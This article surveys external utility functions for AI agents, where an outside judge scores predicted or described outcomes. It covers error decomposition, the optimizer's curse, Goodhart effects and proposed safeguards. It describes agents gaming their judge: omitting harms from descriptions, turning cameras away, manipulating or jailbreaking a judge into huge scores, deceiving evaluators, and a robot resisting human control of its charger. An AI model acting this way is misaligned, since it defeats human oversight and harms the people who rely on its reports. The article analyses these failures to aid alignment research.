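# External utility functions that score outcomes only as the agent predicts and describes them

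## Replacing an AI's utility function with questions to an outside judge

An external utility function is a rule for valuing outcomes that is kept outside the AI agent that uses it. In the textbook picture, an agent has a built-in utility function and uses it to choose between plans. With an external one, the agent asks a judge, either a person or another AI model, about each outcome it is considering and takes the answer as that outcome's value. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its appeal is that nobody has to write human values down as code.

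### Agents, plans and utility functions

Suppose a household robot has to get its owner a cup of coffee. It could brew a pot, buy a cup at a café, or steal a neighbour's. The robot's world model predicts what will happen under each plan. Its utility function gives each predicted outcome a number, higher for better, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest number. The forum question *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* gives the standard example of such a function, which is 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. This function goes badly wrong because it leaves out nearly everything else the owner cares about. It gives a 1 to stealing the neighbour's cup, and also to brewing a pot but knocking a child down on the way back.

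Forecasts are rarely certain, so an agent of this kind maximizes expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the products:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

If brewing succeeds nine times in ten and the café is open only six times in ten, the two plans are worth 0.9 and 0.6. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions this frame for alignment. It lists expected-utility maximization among the theses of a "preferentist" approach and argues that the field has to go beyond treating human preferences as basic. The probabilities in such a calculation are the agent's own estimates. As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out, an agent has no direct access to the true state of its environment; it holds a distribution of beliefs over possible states, and it should plan against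 the whole distribution, including the less likely courses of events.

All of this assumes that the agent already has the function U. Beren Millidge, writing for the AI company Conjecture, calls such a function a utility oracle. It is built into the agent from the start and can assign a consistent value to any state of the world. In his account of planning, the agent takes in an observation, updates its estimate of the state of the world, generates plans, and uses its world model to predict what would happen under each one. It then scores each prediction with the utility function and executes the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest. In chess or Go the function is easy to write, because the rules define both the positions and what counts as winning. Millidge argues that nobody can write it for complex goals in the real world, and he illustrates this by trying to write one for a paperclip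 maximizer, a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips.

Even that crude aim needs a function with a definite input. If the input is the agent's sensor data, the programmers have to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like to those sensors. The agent also gains nothing from paperclips it is not looking at, so it would do best to keep staring at the ones it has. A new camera would disrupt the function too. If the input is the agent's internal estimate of the world, paperclips it cannot see do count, but the programmers have to know in advance how a much more capable future system will represent paperclips. Millidge admits he cannot prove the task impossible, but he concludes that real agents will use a learned utility function, fitted to examples of states paired with values. His model case is AIXI, an idealized theoretical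 agent. One commenter objected that AIXI receives rewards through an input channel and has no utility function at all, but granted that the argument still holds with this correction.

### The breakpoint proposal

Even if nobody can write an AI's utility function, somebody could still supply its values one at a time. One such proposal starts from a debugging trick. A programmer has code that works except for one function she cannot get right. She sets a breakpoint, a marker that halts execution, inside that function. Each time the program stops there, she works out a sensible return value, types it into the debugger and lets the program continue. As long as her values are sensible, the program should work correctly, since the rest of the code does.

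The proposal assumes that nobody can write an AI's utility function, so it has a person supply the values instead. When the planner calls the function, the code sends a developer or some other person a description of a possible world and waits for a number in reply. It returns that number to the planner, which continues as if the code had computed it. For the coffee robot, one message might describe a world where the owner has a fresh cup, the neighbour still has hers and nobody is hurt. Another might describe a world where the owner has the same cup but a child has a bruised knee. The owner would give the second world a lower number, without having had to think of children in advance.

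People are slow, however. A planner that compares a million outcomes would keep a judge who takes a minute over each one busy for almost two years without sleep. The proposal therefore gives most of the work to a learned stand-in:

1. From the answers the judge has given so far, the agent learns a fast function that approximates the judge's replies.
2. It searches for a plan that scores well on the fast function.
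3. Where necessary, it sends the predicted result of that plan to the judge.
4. It updates the fast function with the judge's answer.

The agent would also consult the judge when it is especially unsure about an outcome, or when the outcome would have high impact or strategic importance. The fast function is the kind of learned utility function Millidge expects, and the judge supplies the examples it learns from.

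The proposal is presented as achieving outer alignment, meaning that the agent maximizes the right objective, because people state directly how desirable each outcome is. It is also presented as achieving a degree of corrigibility. The philosopher Simon Goldstein defines a corrigible AI as one that lets humans change its goals. The agent's fixed code makes it query the judge at certain points and revise the fast function to fit the answers, so that errors in the approximation do not last.

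That is narrower than Goldstein's definition. A reply from the judge corrects the fast function where it differs from the judge's opinion, but it doesn't correct a mistaken opinion unless the judge has a change of mind and the agent asks again. Replies also correct the function only for outcomes the agent asks about. If the function overrates a harmful plan, a final query before execution can catch the mistake, provided the judge gets an accurate description of the outcome, so there is good reason to make that query compulsory. But the search may never propose a plan that the function underrates, and the owner then loses an opportunity without knowing it.

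By the proposal's own account, outer alignment also requires a high degree of interpretability, because people must understand what the agent's world model predicts before they can score it. Critics doubt that a capable agent will think in concepts people share, and an amendment lets the judge refuse to score a description that is too vague or too complicated.

### A language model as the judge

The judge can be a model instead of a human, and one that answers in seconds removes most of the delay. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some writers on alignment argued that language models had come close to supplying an explicit human value function. Their claim is limited to the value identification problem, which is the problem of specifying a function that separates valuable outcomes from the rest well enough for an optimizer to use. They argued that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad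 ones almost as reliably as an average person when the outcomes are described in text. It also gives its judgements in answers that anyone can read, whereas a system that only held knowledge of human values internally might lie about it or withhold it. On this argument, engineers could in the near future query a successor that also handles images and other media, and use its replies as a value function about as good as human judgement.

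The argument's proponents do not claim that GPT-4 or any other AI cares about maximizing the function. They treat getting an AI to care about this as a separate, unsolved problem.

The argument was aimed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had stressed for years how complex human values are. Proponents took MIRI to have expected that specifying values would be hard in itself, and concluded that it should have become more optimistic. People at MIRI reject this reading. They reply that they always expected a sufficiently capable AI to predict human judgements, and thought the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences. A very short instruction can make a program consult GPT-4, but an equally short one could make it dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment.

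An external utility function avoids part of this dispute. If an agent is a planner with a slot for a utility function, connecting that slot to the judge determines what the agent maximizes, and the code shows what it "cares about". But nobody knows how to find such a slot in a large neural network trained end to end, so engineers have to build the agent with one.

### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture of that kind in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module that outputs a single number, the agent's level of discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. This is a utility function with the sign reversed. The module has a hard-wired part, the intrinsic cost, which covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded constraint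 on its behaviour. It also has a trainable part, the critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

LeCun's cost module takes states as input directly, with no message in between. Steve Byrnes's *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes the relevant passage from LeCun's paper, which says the input is either the current state of the world, as the perception module estimates it, or potential future states that the world model predicts. LeCun's lecture slides (2022) show a chain in which the world model turns each state and action into the next state, and a cost term evaluates every state. The cost terms are all differentiable, so an optimizer can calculate which small change to a plan would lower the cost, which it could not do with a human judge.

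The design thus has no describer, the component that turns a predicted outcome into a description for the judge, so it avoids the risk that a describer leaves something out. But somebody has to write a function that reads value off the agent's internal states, which is Millidge's oracle again. Byrnes objects that LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain, curiosity, pleasure in human company and displeasure at human pain as possible ingredients of the intrinsic cost, but gives no pseudocode for any of them. Several of the ingredients also look dangerous to Byrnes, because a robot that minimizes hunger, in the sense of a low battery, has a reason to stop people from controlling its access to the charger.

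Byrnes guesses at how the friendlier drives might be implemented. People rate frames of the robot's video feed from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is feeling joy or praising the robot. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. A robot that kept people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking it in their delirium, might then score almost perfectly. Byrnes allows that LeCun may have something better in mind, so the example counts against one way of filling the module, not against the architecture. The network in Byrnes's sketch looks at video frames because people can rate pictures. Reading states directly is harder, because people have no comparable way to rate the internal state of a neural network.

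LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to keep the agent from drifting into bad behaviour, but this would protect a bad specification as well as a good one. Under the breakpoint proposal, the judge can instead revise any answer.

### Web agents that simulate and score

Some working agents that operate websites already consult a separate scorer, on a modest scale. They do this because a click on a live shopping site may place an order that the agent cannot undo to try something else. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented WebDreamer, which simulates the effect of an action before committing to it. A later paper on computer-use agents, *R-WoM* (2025), credits WebDreamer with pioneering the approach.

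At each step, WebDreamer uses a language model to propose several actions and discard those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, the world model, also a language model, receives the current page and describes which elements it predicts would appear, disappear or change. A scorer then receives this description along with the user's request, the actions so far and a screenshot of the current page. It marks the simulated run as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages the marks over several simulations of the same action to get a rough estimate of expected utility, then executes the action with the highest average. It then observes the real page and repeats the process.

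An agent that reacts to each page without planning succeeded on 17.6% of tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on self-hosted sites. Planning with GPT-4o as both world model and scorer raised the success rate to 23.6%. On two benchmarks that use real websites, it rose from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%. The last gain amounts to five tasks out of 104. The forecasts do help the scorer, though. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer rate the bare actions, the agent did only slightly better than the reactive one and much worse than the full system.

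They also checked the scores against known correct actions at 141 decision points. With GPT-4o as the world model, the correct action had or tied for the highest score at about 81% of them. Counting ties as successes somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. In 52% of tasks, the correct action had or tied for the highest score at every step.

Those numbers come from 2024 models, but the design is still in use. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, calls it the propose–simulate–score pattern and finds it in several other agents. One of them, WMA, uses a world model that writes free-form descriptions of the differences between one state and the next. Another, SimuRA, represents the states themselves as natural-language summaries. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests whether a world model's forecasts are more useful to a ranker comparing actions when the model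 is trained in a different way, rather than simply to predict the next state.

Whether forecasts are worth making depends on what other information the agent has. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports little benefit for agents that already have tutorials. Its version of WebDreamer uses a single model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to propose actions, forecast their results and score the forecasts, so the judge is external only in the sense that it answers a separate query. Some bad scores came from the original limit on reply length, which cut off about 10–16% of the scorer's answers before they reached a verdict. Each of those counted as 0 until the researchers raised the limit.

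*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a variant that works in simulated text environments. For each candidate action, the world model predicts the next observation, and a critic estimates the value of the resulting situation. No model has access to the simulator's internal state. In ScienceWorld, one of the two environments, observations show when an episode has ended, so the world model can also predict an ending. When it does, the predicted ending determines the value instead of the critic, so the agent values a predicted success as much as an actual one.

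### What reaches the judge

WebDreamer predicts outcomes in sentences, so the prediction is also the description. In the breakpoint proposal, the world model makes the prediction and a separate describer puts it into words. In both cases, the judge cannot inspect the outcome because the agent has not acted yet. Gu and colleagues therefore warn the scorer in its instructions that the predicted changes may not be faithful to the real website, and advise it to treat unreasonable ones as a probable sign of failure. To follow that advice, the scorer has the predicted text, the record of earlier steps, a picture of the page before the action, and its general knowledge of websites.

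The analogy with debugging fails here. A programmer at a breakpoint can look up the exact values that her program passed to the unfinished function, but the coffee robot's owner cannot look up anything comparable. If the robot fails to foresee the collision with the child, or foresees it but leaves it out of the message, the owner reads about a fresh cup of coffee and gives a high score to the robot's description of its forecast.

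## What the judge scores, and how search selects for its errors

Scoring a plan takes three steps, and each can add an error. The agent predicts the plan's outcome, the describer turns the prediction into a message, and the judge scores the message. Comparing the plan's value at each step shows where a wrong score comes from.

### Four values for one plan

Let T be the true value of a plan, meaning the value of what would happen if the agent carried it out. P is the value of the outcome the agent predicts, D is the value of the outcome as described, and S is the judge's score. T, P and D all follow one standard, which is what the people the agent works for would think of an outcome if they understood it fully. Then:

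S − T = (S − D) + (D − P) + (P − T)

In words, the score minus the true value equals the judging error plus the description error plus the prediction error. D and P cancel on the right, so the equation holds for any plan. It doesn't show how large the errors are, and they can offset each other. If a judge marks everything 3 points too low and the agent's forecast is 3 points too optimistic, the score is correct. When the outcome is uncertain, T, P and D are expected values, and a wrong probability counts as a prediction error.

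No description is complete, so D needs a convention for whatever the description omits. Taking a description at face value means assuming that nothing unusual happens to the things it leaves out. For example, if the coffee robot's message doesn't mention a child, D is the value of a morning on which the child is fine.

Some designs merge the prediction and description steps. In the web agent WebDreamer, the prediction is also the description, so the description error is zero. But some of that error is only reclassified, because any change to the page that the text leaves out now counts as a prediction error.

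### Clearing algae from a reservoir

Suppose a water company asks an agent to clear the algae from a reservoir, and the agent compares four plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | True value (T) | Predicted (P) | Described (D) | Score (S) | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerate the water | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Add an untested enzyme | −2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Prediction: +10 |
| Dose with copper | −5 | −5 | 9 | 9 | Description: +14 |
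| Rake the shoreline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Judging: +9 |

Aeration would work fairly well, and the agent, the describer and the judge make no errors about it. The agent expects the enzyme to dissolve the algae harmlessly, but the dying algae would release toxins into the water. Copper would clear the reservoir in a week but kill the fish in the river below the dam. The agent predicts both effects, but the message mentions only the clear water. Raking would remove a little algae near the boat ramp. The message about it is accurate, but so movingly worded that the judge gives it full marks.

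The agent picks raking, which has the highest score. If the company notices the problem and strikes raking off the list, the agent picks copper. If the company strikes off copper as well, the agent picks the enzyme, and it picks aeration only after the enzyme is struck off too. The true values of raking, copper, the enzyme and aeration are 1, −5, −2 and 6, respectively.

The company would get the same sequence by repairing the steps one at a time, starting with the judge. With a perfect judge, raking scores 1 and copper wins with 9. With a perfect describer too, copper scores −5 and the enzyme wins with 8. If the company repaired only the judge, it would go from wasting money harmlessly to filling a river with dead fish. If it also repaired the describer, it would still be worse off than when it started. The example is designed to produce this result, and in other cases a single repair would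 help. But it shows that a more accurate judge does not guarantee a better choice while other errors remain.

With four plans, the company can rule out the overrated ones until it reaches aeration. When an agent compares a million plans, thousands of overrated ones may rank above aeration, and the company may not learn that a plan was overrated until the agent has carried it out.

### Why a description leaves out the dead fish

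The message about copper omits the fish, but that doesn't mean any part of the system tried to hide them. The omission could happen in three ways, depending on the design.

The simplest problem is an honest summary that loses detail. Suppose the describer always reports water clarity, cost and time, and has no heading for the river. An engineer who has already chosen a plan for other reasons uses the system to score it. The summary may hide harm to the river, but it may equally hide a benefit, such as better conditions for birds downstream. Designs that use the score only to check a plan chosen by other means have this problem and no worse one.

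Suppose the agent now searches thousands of plans, using the same honest describer, and chooses the one with the best score. A heavier dose of copper makes the reservoir clearer and kills more fish. The score reflects the clearer water but not the dead fish, so the search moves towards heavier doses. This happens even though no part of the system represents the judge's blind spots and every summary is as accurate as its format allows. The breakpoint proposal, in which the planner pauses and sends a person a description of each outcome, works the same way if the describer is fixed in advance.

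This example depends on the trade-off between clear water and live fish. If one plan in ten poisoned the river, with no effect on clarity, cost or time, a search over the summaries would choose a poisonous plan one time in ten, no more often than a random draw. Search selects for a hidden harm when avoiding it would worsen something that the summary does show. This is probably common, because precautions usually take time and money.

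In the remaining case, the system chooses the description for its score. Engineers may train the describer on the judge's scores, so that it learns whichever wording scores well. The planner may search over pairs of plans and messages. Or a plan may include steps that change the describer's inputs, such as turning the cameras away from the river. Among the possible messages about the copper plan, this kind of search keeps one that doesn't mention the fish. Training on scores is enough to produce this result, even if the agent doesn't understand deception. An agent with a good model of the judge could also do it deliberately.

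In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, who studies how AI systems trained on human ratings come to mislead the raters, discusses a formal definition that helps to separate these cases. "Deceptive inflation" concerns what a person believes about the agent's return, the total reward it earns. The definition compares the agent with a reference policy, another way of behaving that supplies a baseline level of human error. An honest but lossy summary would produce some error whatever the agent did, so that error belongs in the baseline, and inflation is the error that the agent's own behaviour adds to it.

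This distinction affects which repairs work. If an honest describer leaves out the river only because its report has no heading for it, adding the heading solves the problem for rivers, but a system that chooses its wording to raise its score can make the new entry sound attractive too.

### The optimizer's curse

Search also favours overrated plans when the errors are pure noise, with no trade-off or bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

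The proof is short. In the version that Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, it goes as follows, with the symbols changed to match those above:

1. Let a be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is truly best.
2. Since a has the highest score, S(a) ≥ S(b). Since b is truly best, T(a) ≤ T(b).
3. Therefore S(a) − T(a) ≥ S(b) − T(b).
4. The right-hand side is the error on one fixed plan, which is zero on average. So the average error on the winner is zero or more.

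The effect grows with the number of plans. If the plans are all equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan's expected error is 0.85 for three plans, about 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The growth is slow when errors are normal because each extra point of error is much rarer than the one before.

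Expected disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. If one plan is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit and the error in its score matters less. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans with true values evenly spaced around zero. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they fixed an error in the simulation and found that disappointment falls more slowly as the gap between plans widens than they had first reported. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring plans, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, even though the best plan wins 73% of the time. With a gap of two, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

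Shared errors matter less than independent ones. A judge who scores every plan 2 points too high doesn't change which plan is chosen. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect on disappointment with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks an overrated option. If the errors always match, the chosen option is overrated only half the time, and its estimate is correct on average.

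An agent that picks an overrated plan will be disappointed, but it loses nothing by that choice if all the plans are equally good. It loses when some scores are less reliable than others, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but rolls of twenty-sided dice have distorted their labels, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

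The remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is a belief about how good such plans usually are. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recalls that another paper took a similar statistical approach a year later. With normal distributions and a prior average of zero, the corrected score is:

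corrected score = S × (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the true values of reservoir plans have a mean of about 0 and a variance of 9. The company knows forecasts about untested chemicals are unreliable, so it gives the enzyme an error variance of 9 and every other plan an error variance of 1. The enzyme's score falls from 8 to 4, while aeration's falls only from 6 to 5.4 and now ranks higher. But copper still scores 8.1 and raking 9. The correction reduces a score only as much as the company expects it to be wrong, and the company had no reason to distrust those two scores.

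Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty when he asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. A search over a very large space of plans will also find plans for which the prior is too optimistic or the error variance too small.

### When large errors are not rare enough

Huge errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but much more likely under a heavy-tailed one, where the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for instance, looks much like a bell curve in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. If errors follow it, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans has an expected error of about 8 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for normal errors. For a million plans, the figures are about 80 and 4.9.

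In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens to true value as selection gets stricter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, assumed to be independent of V, and look at the average V among options that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has sufficiently lighter tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average V back to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without bound as the threshold rises.

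An extreme score can come from an extreme true value or an extreme error, and the more likely source is whichever takes extreme values more often. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors have the same normal distribution, a plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. If the errors instead follow the heavy-tailed t-distribution, a score of 10 implies an expected true value of only about 0.4, and a score of 100 implies about 0.04, because the higher score is almost certainly all error. An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concludes that one shouldn't optimize too hard for a measurement with heavy-tailed error, but can optimize as hard as possible if the error is light-tailed.

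Kwa and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model that was trained on people's ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but this isn't enough when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave exactly as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something with an extremely high reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and the replies are no more useful than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a less technical account of the same work, adds that such a model's behavior would be hard to distinguish from the original's. A commenter replied that rewards that large should stand out during training.

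The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, seemed mostly to be light-tailed. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's distributions on random text were ambiguous. A search for strings that the larger model would overrate found none scoring above about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for an ordinary chat model's replies. These results are mildly reassuring about small reward models of 2024, but less so about a judge who can write down any number. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that an agent might manipulate a person or jailbreak a model into writing an enormous one.

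An obvious precaution is to limit the scale, say to scores between 0 and 10. This rules out infinite scores, but raking already scored 10. If a good plan and many bad ones all reach the top of the scale, the score can't separate them.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice, and it fails in the reservoir example, where heavier copper doses produce both the benefit and the hidden harm. Without independence, light-tailed errors no longer guarantee good results. Some readers of the earlier work thought catastrophe was much more likely to come from errors linked to what people care about than from independent errors with heavy tails.

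### Agents that aim at the grade

Noise would mislead any agent that compares many options. A further argument, from 2022, applies to agents whose only aim is a high evaluation. In such a design, an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If engineers succeed in making a high grade the actor's only goal, the actor will search for whatever plans the grader scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake. An agent with an external utility function fits this pattern, with the planner as the actor and the judge as the grader.

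The argument uses a story about a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. She can make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first, he settles down and studies in either case.

The boy who cares about his mother's evaluations then gets better at predicting them. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realizing it, overrates any plan that involves the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became vastly more intelligent than her, he might discover an argument, or some meaningless pattern of marks on a blackboard, that would make her give a rating of ten million. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for any of this, because a higher rating is no use to him unless he is working hard.

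Neither boy tampers with his mother's report or bribes her. The grader can also be hypothetical. If plans were scored by the rating Albert Einstein would give them after thinking for a while, the actor would still look for plans that Einstein would overrate. The problem doesn't depend on human values being complicated, either. The argument's proponents expect a superintelligent actor to exploit even a grader of plans for making diamonds or petting dogs. They also consider it a mistake in principle to build a machine from two opposing parts and hope that the grader wins.

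Much of the argument depends on the claim that every grader makes mistakes that a capable actor can find. The claim is false for a program that checks finished games of noughts and crosses for three in a row, because the program can list every position. It is far more plausible for graders of plans in the open world, where no person or neural network has encountered more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

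The contrast between the boys is another weak point. The boy who values hard work still has to estimate which plans involve it, and if he compared a million of them, he would tend to pick one he had overestimated. The argument's proponents accept that nobody fully escapes the optimizer's curse, but they reply that it stays mild for someone who considers a few sensible plans and isn't searching for flaws in his own judgement. So part of the boy's advantage comes from searching less, which an agent with an external judge could also do. The rest comes from what he cares about, and the story leaves open how to build a machine like him.

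### A judge that is right about ordinary cases

Critics made a related objection to the claim that GPT-4 comes close to supplying an explicit human value function. Developers trained GPT-4 partly on people's approval of its answers, so critics argued that when it is asked how good an outcome is, it gives the sort of answer people would have approved of. That approval is a proxy for the outcome's value, and an optimizer can exploit it like any other proxy. The difficulty of specifying human values then lies in training the model to use what it knows about those values in its answers, and any flaw in that training becomes a flaw in the value function.

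Defenders can still point out that GPT-4 gives sensible answers in practice, and the critic who stated the objection most clearly agreed that a more advanced and better-aligned model might eventually supply a good value function.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different sets of questions in mind. A person testing a judge tends to ask about ordinary situations, whereas a planner asks about outcomes it has selected from a large number. Suppose a judge scores 99% of 1,000 plans correctly and mistakenly gives the other ten full marks. Random spot checks will make it look reliable. But if only one plan deserves full marks, an agent that picks at random among the top scorers will choose a bad plan ten times out of eleven. Even a judge that matched human judgement could have this problem, because a person's grades are also a proxy when an optimizer is selecting for them.

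### Searching less

If search selects for the judge's errors, the agent could reduce the problem by considering fewer plans. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, cutting a list of equally good plans from 1,000 to 10 reduces the expected error in the top plan's score from 3.2 to 1.5. WebDreamer already scores only a handful of actions at each step.

A short list helps only if its source is mostly sound. In the reservoir example, aeration loses to each of the other three plans, so it would still lose on a list of two. The company would do better to get its list from someone whose plans are usually ordinary and safe. If engineers have trained the plan generator on the judge's scores, most of the search happened during training, and the ten plans it proposes may all be ones the judge overrates. With a short list, the agent also misses good plans that nobody thought of.

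Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016, turns this into a rule with a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that competent water engineers would propose. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm, without subtracting any benefits, therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if an adversary chose the errors in the scores.

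Suppose that one in a thousand of these engineers' plans is a disaster to which the judge gives its highest score. An agent that picks the top-scoring plan will choose such a disaster whenever the list includes one. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% will choose one at most 1% of the time, because it makes no plan more than ten times as likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends a similar limit on how much more likely any action can become, and reports that this limit still yields some true utility when errors are heavy-tailed.

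The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 2% of the engineers' plans are disasters of this kind, the top 10% could contain all of them, and the agent would then choose one 20% of the time. Drawing from all possible sequences of actions would be no better, since nearly all of those are useless and nothing makes the high-scoring ones safe. Critics of quantilization therefore ask who supplies the distribution and how anyone would know where to set q. The risk also accumulates, so an agent that runs an independent 1% risk on each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

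### Hiding the function from the agent

Another proposal is to stop the agent from learning how its utility function works. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) describes an "oblivious agent" whose utility function has a hidden part. The agent can submit a possible state of the world to the hidden part and get a score back, but can't look inside it. After choosing an action, the agent forgets the score of the state it is aiming for, and it can't delete anything else from its memory. Its full utility is the hidden score minus a penalty for whatever it knows about the hidden function.

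Secrecy alone would achieve nothing, because a search only has to compare the scores that come back. The planner in the breakpoint proposal can't see how the judge reaches its scores either. Garcia's design relies on penalizing the agent for having information about the hidden function. When the agent misbehaves, its designers correct it by telling it what it did wrong, which gives it some of that information. It can't forget what it learned, so the penalty applies from then on. A clever agent will foresee this, work out what its designers want, and do that to avoid being corrected. Garcia concludes that the agent will behave well whatever the hidden function is, and that greater intelligence will make it better behaved.

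In the reservoir, copper scores 9 and aeration scores 6. If the agent is certain that the company would find the dead fish and correct it, any penalty above 3 makes aeration the better choice. If it puts the chance of discovery at 5%, the penalty has to be above 60, because the agent counts only 5% of it. Garcia correctly argues that a large enough penalty always exists unless the agent is certain of getting away with it, but the designers have to fix the penalty in advance. Whatever figure they choose, an agent that becomes good enough at avoiding detection will find deception worthwhile.

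In the enzyme case, however, the agent sincerely expects the enzyme to work, so it expects no correction and the penalty doesn't affect its choice. Garcia adds that the agent might try to change what its designers want, and that it isn't clear whether anyone could build the scheme into a large language model. He did not test the scheme because he thought no agent at the time understood other minds well enough.

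### What the judge would say if it knew

In the proposals above, the agent still takes the judge's score at face value. In Michael Cohen's *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, an evaluator watches the agent's actions and observations and enters rewards. The agent assumes that each reward reflects both what the evaluator values and what the evaluator believes about the state of the world. It tries to maximize the utility the evaluator would assign if the evaluator knew the true state.

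For example, suppose an agent can take an action called "delude" before attempting its task. The agent is nearly certain that this action works, but the evaluator is fairly sure that they are in a similar world where it has no effect. If the agent deludes the evaluator first, the evaluator will probably believe that they have reached the valuable state and give a high reward, so an agent that maximizes reward would do this. Cohen's agent attempts the task honestly, because it knows that the evaluator wouldn't value the state they would really be in so highly.

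In the copper case, the method would have the agent reason that the judge gave 9 to a message that didn't mention the fish, and would have given −5 to the full story. The agent therefore no longer gains anything by leaving things out. The enzyme case remains a problem, because "the true state" here can only mean the state the agent believes to be true.

Raking is less clear-cut, because the judge had all the facts and was swayed by the wording. An agent that explains every reward by the evaluator's values and beliefs has no separate category for the effect of wording, and might conclude that the judge greatly values a tidy shoreline.

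The same ambiguity affects the copper plan in a milder form. A score of 9 could come from a judge who doesn't know about the fish or from one who knows and doesn't care. The agent needs something more to tell them apart, such as scores for messages that mention dead fish, or sensible initial assumptions about people.

Some readers objected that it's unclear what counts as the evaluator, or as deceiving one. The reply was that the agent doesn't need a definition of either, because the evaluator is a real person who sits at a computer and types in rewards, and the word "deception" appears only in arguments about how the agent will behave, not in its code. Cohen says only that he has not identified a form of deception that the agent would obviously have an incentive to pursue, which doesn't prove that none exists. The construction is also theoretical. Its model of the world covers every computable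 environment of a very general kind, and it allows for every computable starting belief, so a working version would have to use approximations, which would introduce their own errors.

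## When the agent's predictions are wrong

If the describer reports everything the agent predicts and the judge values every description correctly, any error in the score comes from the agent's prediction. This happened with the untested enzyme for the reservoir, which scored 8 but was worth −2.

### Why search leads to unfamiliar plans

A world model learns from records of what happened after past actions. The water company might have thousands of records of aeration and none of the enzyme. The model's forecasts for aeration will then be close, but its forecast for the enzyme could be far too high or too low. The optimizer's curse is therefore worst where data are scarcest, because the most inflated forecasts occur there.

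A few unfamiliar plans are enough to distort the agent's choice. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 equally good plans with normally distributed errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 990 familiar plans and 5 for the ten unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar plans will get the top score about 95% of the time.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same drift in planners that adjust a sequence of actions bit by bit to improve the predicted result. Engineers typically train the world model on expert demonstrations, but nothing keeps the planner's actions close to an expert's. Errors also accumulate, because the model bases each prediction on the one before. A slight error at the first step gives the model an input less like its training data, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

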